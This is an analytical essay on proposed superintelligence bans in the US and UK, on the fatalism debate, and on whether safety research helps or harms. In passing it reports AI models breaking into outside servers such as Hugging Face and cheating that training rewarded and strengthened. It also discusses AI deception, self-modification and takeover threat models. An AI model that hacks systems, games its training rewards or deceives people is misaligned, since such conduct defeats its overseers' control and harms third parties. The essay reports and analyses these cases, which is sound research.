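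The Act would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That threshold is ten times the main limit in MIRI's draft agreement, but would still cover a new system on the scale of GPT-4. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

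After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system to be modified, disconnected from the internet or disabled. These are all operational safeguards, so the sponsors evidently think that most advanced AI can be safe enough once competent officials supervise it.

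The pause therefore rests mainly on the claim about conditions, and it could be lifted once an institution exists. The department would have to write rules, but nobody would have to show that the rules worked. Congress could extend the pause for years by refusing to fund the department, and a president who disliked the pause could end it early by quickly appointing people who would write weak rules.

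No charter or test could make superintelligence legal. The department would supervise the destruction of any that existed, and individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Act thus treats the danger from superintelligence as inherent and the danger from most other advanced AI as operational.

### Reasons for a permanent ban

A literally permanent ban requires arguing either that superintelligence is impossible to control or that even a controlled one would be unacceptable. The sponsors and their supporters mostly give weaker reasons. Sanders's complaint that the companies do not fully understand their technology and are losing control of it is about the present. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports a later speech in which he granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced and that AI might develop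 safely. He still wanted Congress to act on the warnings, which is an argument from insufficient knowledge.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes two AI company employees who support the Act. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path and that a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Both are good reasons for a ban, but they better support one that can be lifted. If superintelligence could go extremely right, a permanent ban would forgo a great deal.

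Casar warns about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans" as well as about rogue AI, which comes closer to a reason for a permanent ban. If nobody could ever be trusted with so much power, solving alignment would not be a reason to lift the ban. It may be true that nobody could, but that is a claim about human institutions, and its defenders would have to explain why no future institution could be trusted with that power.

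There is also a practical case for leaving out a lifting condition. Congress could repeal the ban if researchers found a safe method, but both houses would have to pass the repeal, and the president would have to sign it or be overridden. If the law included a lifting condition, a department or a court might decide that it had been met, perhaps under pressure from AI companies. So a supporter who believes that present methods are lethal, but not that every method must be, could still prefer a permanent ban because ending it would take an act of Congress.

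### The definition and the AI of late 2026

The definition of 3 September was far too broad because it included systems that "match" humans. People usually distinguish superintelligence from AI that merely equals humans. The best models of late 2026 already match people at a wide range of tasks, including programming, translation and mathematics, so the sponsors' ban would arguably have covered existing models.

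"Exceeds" and "most domains" are better, but they do not specify which humans to compare against. A model that writes better legal memos than nearly all adults but worse ones than a good lawyer exceeds human performance only if the standard is the average person. Current models may already exceed the average person at most tasks done in writing, but they probably do not yet exceed the best experts in most domains. Whether a model exceeds humans in most domains also depends on how somebody counts domains, for example whether law is one or twenty.

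Even the narrower definition covers more systems than the arguments for a ban do. MIRI's case is about AI far beyond humans at nearly everything. A system slightly better than people at 60% of tasks would satisfy "most domains", but it might be unable to overpower anyone. The part of the definition about disempowering humanity describes the danger more directly, but nobody can safely and fully test whether a system could do it.

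Another category in the Act complicates the division between inherent and operational dangers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the Act would also ban AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Unlike the precursors in Sobel's bill, these are traits of a system, and they include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

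The libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) attacks this category. The bill defines a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another is hacking. Yet the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the Act would outlaw systems that the leading companies are already building.

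This seems right, based on the quoted text. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's own contribution to research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the trait about deception is even broader. Any chatbot that can bluff at poker or draft a convincing fake invoice can deceive a human. According to Tom's Guide, the Act would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The sponsors may intend that, but it is hard to see from the wording which of the leading chatbots would avoid the ban.

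The sponsors intend some of this. Casar said that the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities, including the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model if it removed the dangerous trait. On that reading, the law prohibits the trait, and the system can be acceptable without it. But developers may not be able to remove a trait such as deception completely, since it draws on the same abilities as writing fiction or playing a role.

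Reason also objects that the Act would punish what a system could do rather than harm it has done. This is less persuasive, because a law that applied only after harm occurred would be useless if nobody could recover from the first disaster. Governments also already restrict explosives before they cause harm. A better objection is that the penalties apply to reckless violations, not just intentional ones. Recklessness usually involves ignoring a known risk, so an honest mistake might be a defence. But the definition is so vague that an executive could know a model might be illegal and have no way to find out whether it is.

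The table compares what the proposals would stop, and for how long, with the claim that each one needs.

| Proposal | What would stop | Until when | Claim needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Insufficient knowledge, plus a premise about consent |
| ControlAI | AI that no human can control | Indefinitely | Insufficient knowledge |
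| Sobel's bill | AI able to subvert British authorities | Indefinitely | Impossibility, or conditions that will not improve |
| Sanders–Casar Act: superintelligence | AI that exceeds humans in most domains or could disempower humanity | Permanently | Impossibility, or conditions that will not improve |
| Sanders–Casar Act: precursors | AI with any listed trait | For as long as it has the trait | Present methods |
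| Sanders–Casar Act: other advanced AI | Systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | A staffed department has set rules | Conditions |

Supporters who expect Parliament or Congress to repeal the indefinite bans when better methods arrive need only the claim about present methods.

### Pacing, and Trump's refusal

Many company leaders now want governments to do more. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all called for greater oversight, and that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act on the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. But these leaders want governments to pace AI development rather than ban it. OpenAI, for example, has described raising the limits on AI's intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve.

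Pacing resembles a series of short pauses, each of which ends once developers' safeguards are good enough for the next step. This works if success with one generation of models is good evidence about the next, which MIRI denies for the step to superintelligence. Pacing does not specify who decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

Sanders and Casar do not trust the companies to decide. In their press release of 3 September, they say that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause in some circumstances if their safeguards proved inadequate, and complain that none has taken meaningful steps to honour these promises. That is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which paused some of its training after its models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI chose when to pause and could choose when to resume. Casar objects that no other industry sets its own rules according to its own tolerance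 for risk.

President Trump opposes even international pacing. At the United Nations on 22 September, he again rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He described AI as a race that America was leading, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. His conclusion follows only if the winner can control the superintelligence. If MIRI is right about present methods, the people of the first country to build it would die along with everyone else, and an American lead would not help.

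The race argument is stronger against a ban in one country. The Act would require American companies to stop at once but would only instruct the government to seek agreements with other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that Trump could do the same with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. The example shows that rivals can reach an agreement when both fear the same weapon, but it doesn't support stopping first, because Reagan kept his missiles until he had a treaty.

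Some people who share the sponsors' fears think the sponsors went too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited them with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier asked Trump and Xi to make an enforceable, verifiable deal.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill is close to becoming law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's ban, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel's is a private member's bill, a type that rarely passes without government support and that MPs often use to pressure ministers. Parliament scheduled its second reading, the first full debate, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* called the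 bill unlikely to get much further.

The Sanders–Casar Act is still in committee in a Republican-controlled Congress. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his when the next Congress meets in January 2027.

Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might attract some Republicans. In an interview released on 11 November, he said the ban should apply "until we have better control on the situation", so it would have a condition for being lifted and would not need the claim of impossibility. But when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the existing Act, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

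## Whether the claim leads to fatalism

Campaigning for a ban makes sense only if people can still prevent superintelligence. Some critics think the argument from inherent danger undermines the belief that they can. Someone who believes no safeguard works and doubts the world will ever agree to a ban may conclude that nothing can be done.

### Fatalism, pessimism and defeatism

Pessimism is the belief that a bad outcome is likely. Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Defeatism is the behavior of giving up.

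Pessimism, fatalism and giving up don't always go together. A campaigner who puts humanity's chance of survival at 5%, but thinks a treaty would raise it to 30%, is pessimistic without being a fatalist. Someone who is sure that AI will turn out well whatever anyone does is an optimistic fatalist. An exhausted campaigner may give up while still believing that a treaty would work.

"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a conditional statement, like the warning on a bottle of poison. It leaves open whether anyone will build it. To get from there to fatalism takes another premise:

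1. If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die.
2. Somebody will build it, whatever anyone does.
3. Therefore everyone will die, whatever anyone does.

Premise 2 is the inevitability premise, and the words "whatever anyone does" are essential to it. If somebody will only probably build superintelligence, the conclusion is pessimistic but not fatalistic.

Without the premise that superintelligence is inevitable, a more lethal technology gives people more reason to act. Suppose a campaign lowers the chance that anyone builds superintelligence from 90% to 80%. The campaign lowers the chance of extinction from this source by 9.5 percentage points if building superintelligence would be 95% likely to kill everyone, but by only one point if it would be 10% likely to.

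How far the inevitability premise leads to fatalism also depends on which claim about danger it is combined with. It leads fully to fatalism only if making the system safe is impossible. If the claim is only that present methods can't make the system safe, researchers might find better methods before anyone builds it. If the claim is only that we know too little about the system's safety, it might turn out to be safe.

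The claim about conditions is also awkward for advocates of a halt because it partly supports the inevitability premise. If competition is strong enough to keep companies from using good safeguards, it may be strong enough to keep governments from agreeing to a ban. Advocates can answer that safeguards depend on the care each developer takes in private, while a ban would bind every rival at once and inspectors could check it by counting chips. This is reasonable, but it assumes that governments feel less pressure to compete than companies do.

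### Who holds the inevitability premise

A similar premise is common in the AI industry, often as the argument that if America does not build superintelligence, China will. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" but asked the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the post and the reactions to it. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should step in.

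Yudkowsky himself once came close to accepting the premise. On 1 April 2022 he announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the post ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but most of it was serious. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

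But he did not recommend giving up. In the post, he imagines someone asking whether dying with dignity means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle, and answers, "Don't be ridiculous." He measured dignity by how much a person improves humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and on a logarithmic scale every doubling of the odds counts equally. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%.

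This scale was meant to motivate people, since an improvement from 0.1% to 0.2% feels like no improvement. Small contributions could matter a great deal if enough people made them, because ten doublings of the odds would raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 51%. But the scale only makes sense if effort can change the odds, so a fatalist would have no use for it.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains the problem Yudkowsky was trying to solve. People who see no decent chance of success often do nothing instead of doing whatever has the best chance. They might stop working on alignment and stay in bed, or spend a salary from a technology company on short-term pleasures.

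His wording may have made this problem worse. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply from the same month, accepts his strategy but objects that "dying with dignity" normally refers to terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. It suggests "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player who does this works out which cards could still win the game and plans for drawing one of them. Some readers worried that the phrase would encourage reckless schemes, because nobody can list the ways to succeed with AI as a card player can list the winning cards.

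The reply also mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant talk of how "all your plans will fail". Yudkowsky wrote in his own post that he had partly burned himself out and was now trying a little less hard. These two cases of discouraged experts are some evidence that extreme pessimism can lead to defeatism, but they are little evidence of how often it does.

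Yudkowsky and MIRI later became more hopeful about politics, though not about alignment. Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown in *TIME* in March 2023. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) reported that policymakers had begun to discuss extinction after the release of ChatGPT, which gave "a glimmer of hope". A few months later, Harlan (2024) wrote in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI was increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time and that its top priority was now public communication and policy change. MIRI thus became less fatalistic because it doubted that superintelligence was inevitable, though it remained just as worried about the consequences of building it.

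### If a ban is out of reach

The strongest version of the objection is that the hope placed in a treaty is unrealistic. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* compares the book to an impassioned warning that a drug cartel war is about to start on your street, followed by a plea for a stern resolution from the homeowners' association. The reviewer, who has a background in social science and national security, does not think a treaty could do what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

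The review's first historical example is the Kellogg–Briand Pact, which banned war in 1929, ten years before the Second World War. Its second is the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 under which a United Nations commission would have supervised every nuclear project in the world and the United States would then have destroyed its own bombs. The plan resembled what Yudkowsky and Soares propose for AI, and it failed in circumstances the reviewer considers much more favourable than today's.

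When another reader asked for a better solution, the reviewer had none. The only measures that seemed to match the threat were having a world government ban AI or forcing everyone who knows how to build it into a kind of monastery without technology. The reviewer doubted that either would work and suspected that a more realistic political analysis would have led to a book called "Everyone's Going to Die".

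The reviewer is not a fatalist, because he or she is unsure whether AI threatens extinction at all. But someone who accepts both MIRI's account of the technology and the reviewer's account of politics seems to have no alternative to fatalism.

Even that person would have something to do. If a failed campaign delayed superintelligence from 2030 to 2050, most people now alive would get many more years of life, so people's actions would still affect the outcome. Politics could also change during the delay. The reviewer argues elsewhere that an AI might attack while it was still too weak to be sure of winning. If it lost, governments that had refused a treaty might agree to one, though the reviewer concedes that people might just patch the fault and carry on.

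Another reader answered that a ban needs much less than a world government, and that it might be enough for a few major powers to agree to bomb any data centre they could not monitor. Such an agreement would still be very hard to reach, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim otherwise.

### The replies from Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares end If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies with a chapter calling for a worldwide halt, "Shut It Down", and one arguing that people can still bring it about, "Where There's Life, There's Hope". In the book's online supplement, they add that North Korea broke international rules to get nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. They also note that after the Second World War, many experts expected a large nuclear war, which has not happened. They think that if a ban gave people another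 eighty years, that might well be enough.

They also argue that leaders who understood the danger would not cheat on a ban. If they are right, belief in the first premise of the fatalist argument makes the second less likely to be true.

A small example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a government values its own success with superintelligence at 100, a rival's success at 80, a world without superintelligence at 50 and extinction at 0. It thinks that any attempt has a 95% chance of killing everyone. Going ahead is then worth 5. Stopping is worth 50 if the rival also stops, and 4 if the rival goes ahead. If *c* is the chance that the rival stops, stopping is better when

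50*c* + 4(1 − *c*) > 5,

which is true whenever *c* is above about 2%. A government this frightened should stop even if it has almost no faith in its rival. But if it puts the danger at 10%, going ahead is worth 90 and stopping is worth at most 72, so it will go ahead whatever it expects the rival to do.

The inevitability premise would therefore be much weaker if the world accepted MIRI's warning than it is today, so political forecasts based on what leaders believe now cannot show that a ban is permanently impossible. A ban may still be unlikely, because nearly every government able to build superintelligence would have to be this frightened of it, or fear the governments that were.

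Advocates of a halt also say that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable are the real fatalists. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety company and supports a temporary global pause, told critics that giving up on international policy too early is "a loser attitude". Fithian thinks the obvious alternative is to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate with China.

The counter-charge of fatalism is fair against anyone who uses inevitability as an excuse. A company that races because it expects its rivals to race gives them the same reason to race, so its expectation helps to bring the race about. But the semi-outsider reviewer is only being pessimistic in predicting that diplomacy will fail, and calling every such prediction fatalism repeats the mistake critics make about MIRI.

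Doubts about a treaty also need not lead to despair for someone who thinks other measures could help. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris calls the last part of the book "pretty bad" and its recommendations poor. But his organization, Redwood Research, works on keeping AI systems under control, so he still has plenty of other measures to try.

### How people react to frightening messages

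Even if the argument does not logically lead to fatalism, it might still make people who hear it fatalistic. Astral Codex Ten's review of the book describes a disagreement about this. Incrementalists think a moderate message keeps them on good terms with companies, academics and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language and might rise up against AI if somebody made the case plainly.

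The best-known theory of such effects is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. According to the model, people who receive a warning first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems minor or remote, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they judge whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

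People who think they can avert the danger try to do so, which Witte called danger control, while those who think they can't avert it try to get rid of their fear instead, which is fear control. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists defensive reactions that psychologists had already identified in 1953, such as avoiding thoughts about the topic, becoming hostile to whoever raised it, forgetting the message and playing down the threat.

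A warning that everyone will die unless governments sign a treaty seems likely to produce fear control, because the threat could hardly be worse and ordinary readers cannot sign the treaty themselves. The result would probably be closer to defeatism than to fatalism, though, since people who stop thinking about AI may have no settled belief about whether anything could be done.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested this and other theories by combining the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of a comparison group who received a milder message or none. On average, the frightening messages moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), so the average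 person who received one ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

Frightening messages worked better when they included a statement that the recommended response would work or that the audience could manage it. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which the messages backfired, even without such a statement. They did backfire in some individual experiments. In one about bulimia, the effect was −0.60 when the message gave little reassurance and 1.40 when it gave a lot, but each comparison had only 22 participants.

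Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had been stricter, including only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour. Only six qualified, and in those a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (an effect of 0.31). This tests Witte's model more directly, but six studies are few, and finding no effect at low efficacy does not show that people gave up.

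A later analysis is closer to the case of AI because it separates messages that do not say whether the remedy works from messages that cast doubt on it. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 participants. The average effect was 0.35 when the message said the remedy worked, 0.18 when it did not mention this, and 0.23 when it cast doubt on the remedy. So even discouraging messages moved people slightly in the recommended direction. Telling people that they were personally able to act made no significant difference.

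These results are fairly encouraging for a campaign that says a treaty would work, and they give little support to the fear that bleak warnings do worse than make people passive. But the discouraging messages were much milder than a warning that everyone will die. One was that people can catch HIV even while using a condom. About 80% of the messages concerned health, where a person can usually reduce the danger alone. In the 11 comparisons about environmental or social problems, the average effect was only 0.06.

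Most of the research also measures what people say they will do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, the frightening message made no difference.

### Doom and gloom about the climate

Climate change is a better comparison, because nobody can stop it alone and campaigners have argued for years about whether bleak messages help. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each participant to one intervention or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, meant to cause negative emotions.

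The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. Finally, participants could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to have a tree planted for each page a participant completed.

The doom message increased willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But it reduced the number of trees people earned and lowered support for climate policies among participants who already doubted climate change. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the bleak message may have made planting a few trees seem futile.

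Helplessness would fit the objection to MIRI well, but the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may instead have run short of time or patience. An appeal to work together also reduced tree planting, and it is hard to see why such an appeal would make people feel helpless. The experiment did not measure helplessness directly, so it cannot settle which explanation is right.

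The results for policy support matter more for a campaign that wants a treaty, because it needs voters more than volunteers for tedious work. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support the most, by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people about effective collective action also raised support among those who already had at least a moderate belief in climate change. If AI is similar, bleak warnings may spread widely but do little to win over sceptics, and examples of successful collective action may do more to build support for a treaty.

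### Messages about AI extinction

There is much less research on AI itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave about the book at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

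The average estimated chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

The increase in support for making the risk a priority is mildly reassuring, because despair after the talk might have reduced that support. But a fatalist can also agree that the world ought to do something. The survey had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Respondents also estimated the risk on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Their higher estimates therefore show greater belief in the conditional claim, but not whether they thought anyone could stop the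 companies.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had AI experts read short texts about AI safety. Their concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the texts caused the increase. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines were much larger and had control groups, but they measured how people judged AI's risks, not whether people thought they could do anything about them.

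None of these studies measured fatalism, and no published experiment on AI extinction messages seems to have done so. Critics who say the message makes people fatalistic are therefore guessing, as are supporters who say it spurs them to act.

A simple experiment could test whether the warning leads to fatalism. Researchers could give one group the warning alone, another the warning with a case that a treaty would work, and a third the warning with the claim that somebody will build superintelligence anyway. They could then ask participants whether anything can still change the outcome, and count how many write to their representatives. Witte's model predicts the most letters from people told that a treaty would work, and the most avoidance among those told that somebody will build it anyway.

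## Whether the claim undercuts safety research

People who think a ban is achievable can still sound fatalistic about safety research. If every safeguard is going to fail, there seems to be little reason to spend a career designing them. Critics worry that safety work does harm if failure is certain, that a halt would deprive researchers of the systems they need to study, and that talk of futility drives away people and money.

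How serious these worries are depends on which claim supports the halt. If nobody could ever control a superintelligence, most research on controlling one is pointless, though research on making narrow systems safer or finding hidden data centres would still be useful. If the claim is that present methods are too dangerous, research becomes more valuable. Suppose a research programme has a one-in-ten chance of finding a method with only a 10% risk of catastrophe, and everyone would then use that method. If present methods carry a 90% risk, the programme lowers the risk by eight percentage points on average. If they carry a 15% risk, it lowers it by only half a point.

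The claim that too little is known also favours research, because a halt justified by ignorance can end only when people learn more. Under the claim about conditions, a new safeguard does little good until companies are made to use it, so some of the effort that goes into research should go into laws and inspections instead.

### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures may be worse than useless. They present the argument as a puzzle, in which reasoning that looks sound leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone will accept.

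They imagine somebody watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, the climber asks for chalk, which would help her get higher but would not stop her from falling eventually. A fall now would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
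2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

The argument implies that nobody should provide safety measures that make a technology more dangerous in future. This does not rule out all safety measures, since sterilising a scalpel doesn't make future scalpels more dangerous. But some AI safety measures may have this effect. RLHF, the training method based on human ratings, made language models more polite and obedient, and arguably also made them into products that companies could sell to pay for stronger ones.

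Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One, which they call optimism, denies that failure is certain. Making disasters rarer would not be enough, because a rarer disaster comes later on average, when AI is more powerful. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and they doubt that it can. Safety measures depend on fallible regulators, programmers and off switches, which can become only so reliable. Near-perfect safety also takes very fine control, which doing damage does not require. Developers might use AI to strengthen safety, but if safety and danger stayed evenly matched, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance.

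Mitigation is like putting a net under the climber on the assumption that she will fall. They answer that limiting damage is even harder than preventing it, just as anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a rock, but cancelling the ripple takes great precision. They concede an exception for measures like handles fixed to the cliff. Handles would help the climber get higher but also give her something to grab as she fell, so she might still come to less harm. Many real safeguards seem to work like these handles. A monitor that alerts staff when an agent attacks another company's server may encourage a developer to run stronger agents, but it also helps staff stop the attack sooner.

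On the holist view, the first failure will be worse, but everything else that happens counts too. People might learn from the failure, AI might do enough good beforehand to outweigh it, or the worst might be coming anyway. To illustrate the last possibility, Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Somebody who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though this makes the first attack a bigger one. The philosophers reply that nobody can be sure AI will end in catastrophe, since a superintelligence might ignore people much as people ignore ants. This reply is surprising because their first premise is that failure is certain, but it doesn't quite contradict that premise, since they define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, not everyone.

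### How certain the failure has to be

Suppose that without a safeguard, an AI is certain to fail early and do 2 units of damage. With the safeguard, any failure would come later and do 10 units. If *p* is the chance of the later failure, the expected damage with the safeguard is 10*p*. Leaving aside any benefits of the AI, the safeguard is harmful only if *p* is above 0.2. If *p* were 0.1, the safeguard would halve the expected damage. The premise of certain failure sets *p* at 1, which makes the safeguard harmful if the later failure would do even slightly more damage than the early one. Without that premise, judging the safeguard requires an estimate of *p*.

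A threshold of 0.2 is not very reassuring, however, because it is the early damage divided by the later damage, and it falls as the later failure gets worse. If the early failure would kill 10,000 people and the later one all eight billion, the safeguard would be harmful if it failed more than about once in 800,000 times. With stakes that high, the argument can hold even if the safeguard is not certain to fail.

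The comparison is more vulnerable in assuming that developers would stop after the early failure. Suppose there is a chance *q* that they carry on without the safeguard and run into the later failure anyway. The expected damage without the safeguard is then 2 + 10*q*, so the safeguard is harmful only if *p* is above 0.2 + *q*. If *q* is 0.5, the safeguard has to fail more than 70% of the time to be harmful. If *q* is 0.8 or more, it can't be harmful.

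After the break-ins of 2026, AI companies tightened their test environments, and OpenAI paused some training, but they went on building stronger models. This suggests that *q* is high after small failures. It might be lower after a disaster that killed 10,000 people. Cappelen and colleagues mention in a footnote that a mild first failure might not stop anyone from climbing, while a severe one might stop everybody for good. They call this reply somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive answer to it.

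Their case for certain failure is also weaker than the premise requires. Fallible regulators and imperfect control are reasons to think that *p* is above 0, but they don't show that it is 1. In a related debate about whether alignment can succeed, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to critics and defend a series of challenges to alignment, including that AIs will form goals that conflict with human ones. A serious challenge may justify a high estimate of *p*, but not certainty. Only the claim of impossibility would make *p* equal to 1 for every safeguard. The claim about present methods makes *p* high for safeguards that rely on those methods and leaves it open for others.

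A reader of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues objected that it overlooks the main safety measure now under discussion, which is halting development. A halt is more like talking the climber down than giving her chalk, and safety research done during a halt doesn't make AI more powerful. The paper does list a ban on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from its argument. So an advocate of a halt could accept all four premises and still support safety research, as long as nobody used the results to justify building a more powerful system.

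### Research without new systems

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause partly for the sake of safety research. Engineers almost never get a complicated system right the first time, so they have to observe its faults, correct them and test it again. Belrose thought a pause would disrupt this process by restricting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well.

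Belrose based this on the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy problems. She thought this work had achieved very little and might have spread misleading ideas, and she pointed out that MIRI, then a leader in the field, had itself admitted failure. She expected another pause to stall alignment research again, with plausible but false theories becoming accepted because nobody could test them.

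She also thought a pause would leave less time for testing afterwards. If AI chips kept improving as they had since 2006, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years. Developers could then make a sudden leap when the pause ended, and she worried most about sudden leaps.

The break-ins of 2026 partly support Belrose, because GPT-4 was far too weak an agent to carry out such attacks, and researchers limited to it could not have studied them properly. But Belrose had also argued that training would almost surely weaken any secret harmful plan, since the training algorithm can adjust every part of a network and such a plan does not help it get good ratings. The break-ins count against this argument because, in OpenAI's case, cheating did earn rewards and training strengthened it.

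Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collects the usual reasons for not slowing down, several of which concern safety research. One is that safety work may go best just before dangerous AI arrives, so developers should get as close as they can and then stop. Another is that rapid progress now might use up the easy gains, so that AI would spend longer at a stage where researchers could learn from it but it was not yet catastrophic. Grace considers these arguments plausible but knows of no decisive analysis, and thinks nearly all of them could go either way.

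Grace's main reply is that extra time is valuable even if a huge effort delays AI by only a couple of years. Research continues during those years, relations between countries can change, and public opinion may shift enough to allow a longer delay. She gives February 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, as an example of how quickly people can change their minds when a lot of new evidence arrives.

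Belrose could accept that a halt would give researchers more time but deny that they would achieve anything with it. Suppose superintelligence is three years away and each year of research on steadily improving systems produces one unit of progress. Without a halt, researchers make three units. During a ten-year halt, with no new systems to study, they might work at 30% of that rate and make three units. If development then took three more years, they would make another three, for a total of six. If better chips had shortened those three years to one, the total would be four, still more than without a halt. A halt leaves researchers worse off only if research nearly stops too. At a tenth of the normal rate, with one year of development after the halt, they would make two units.

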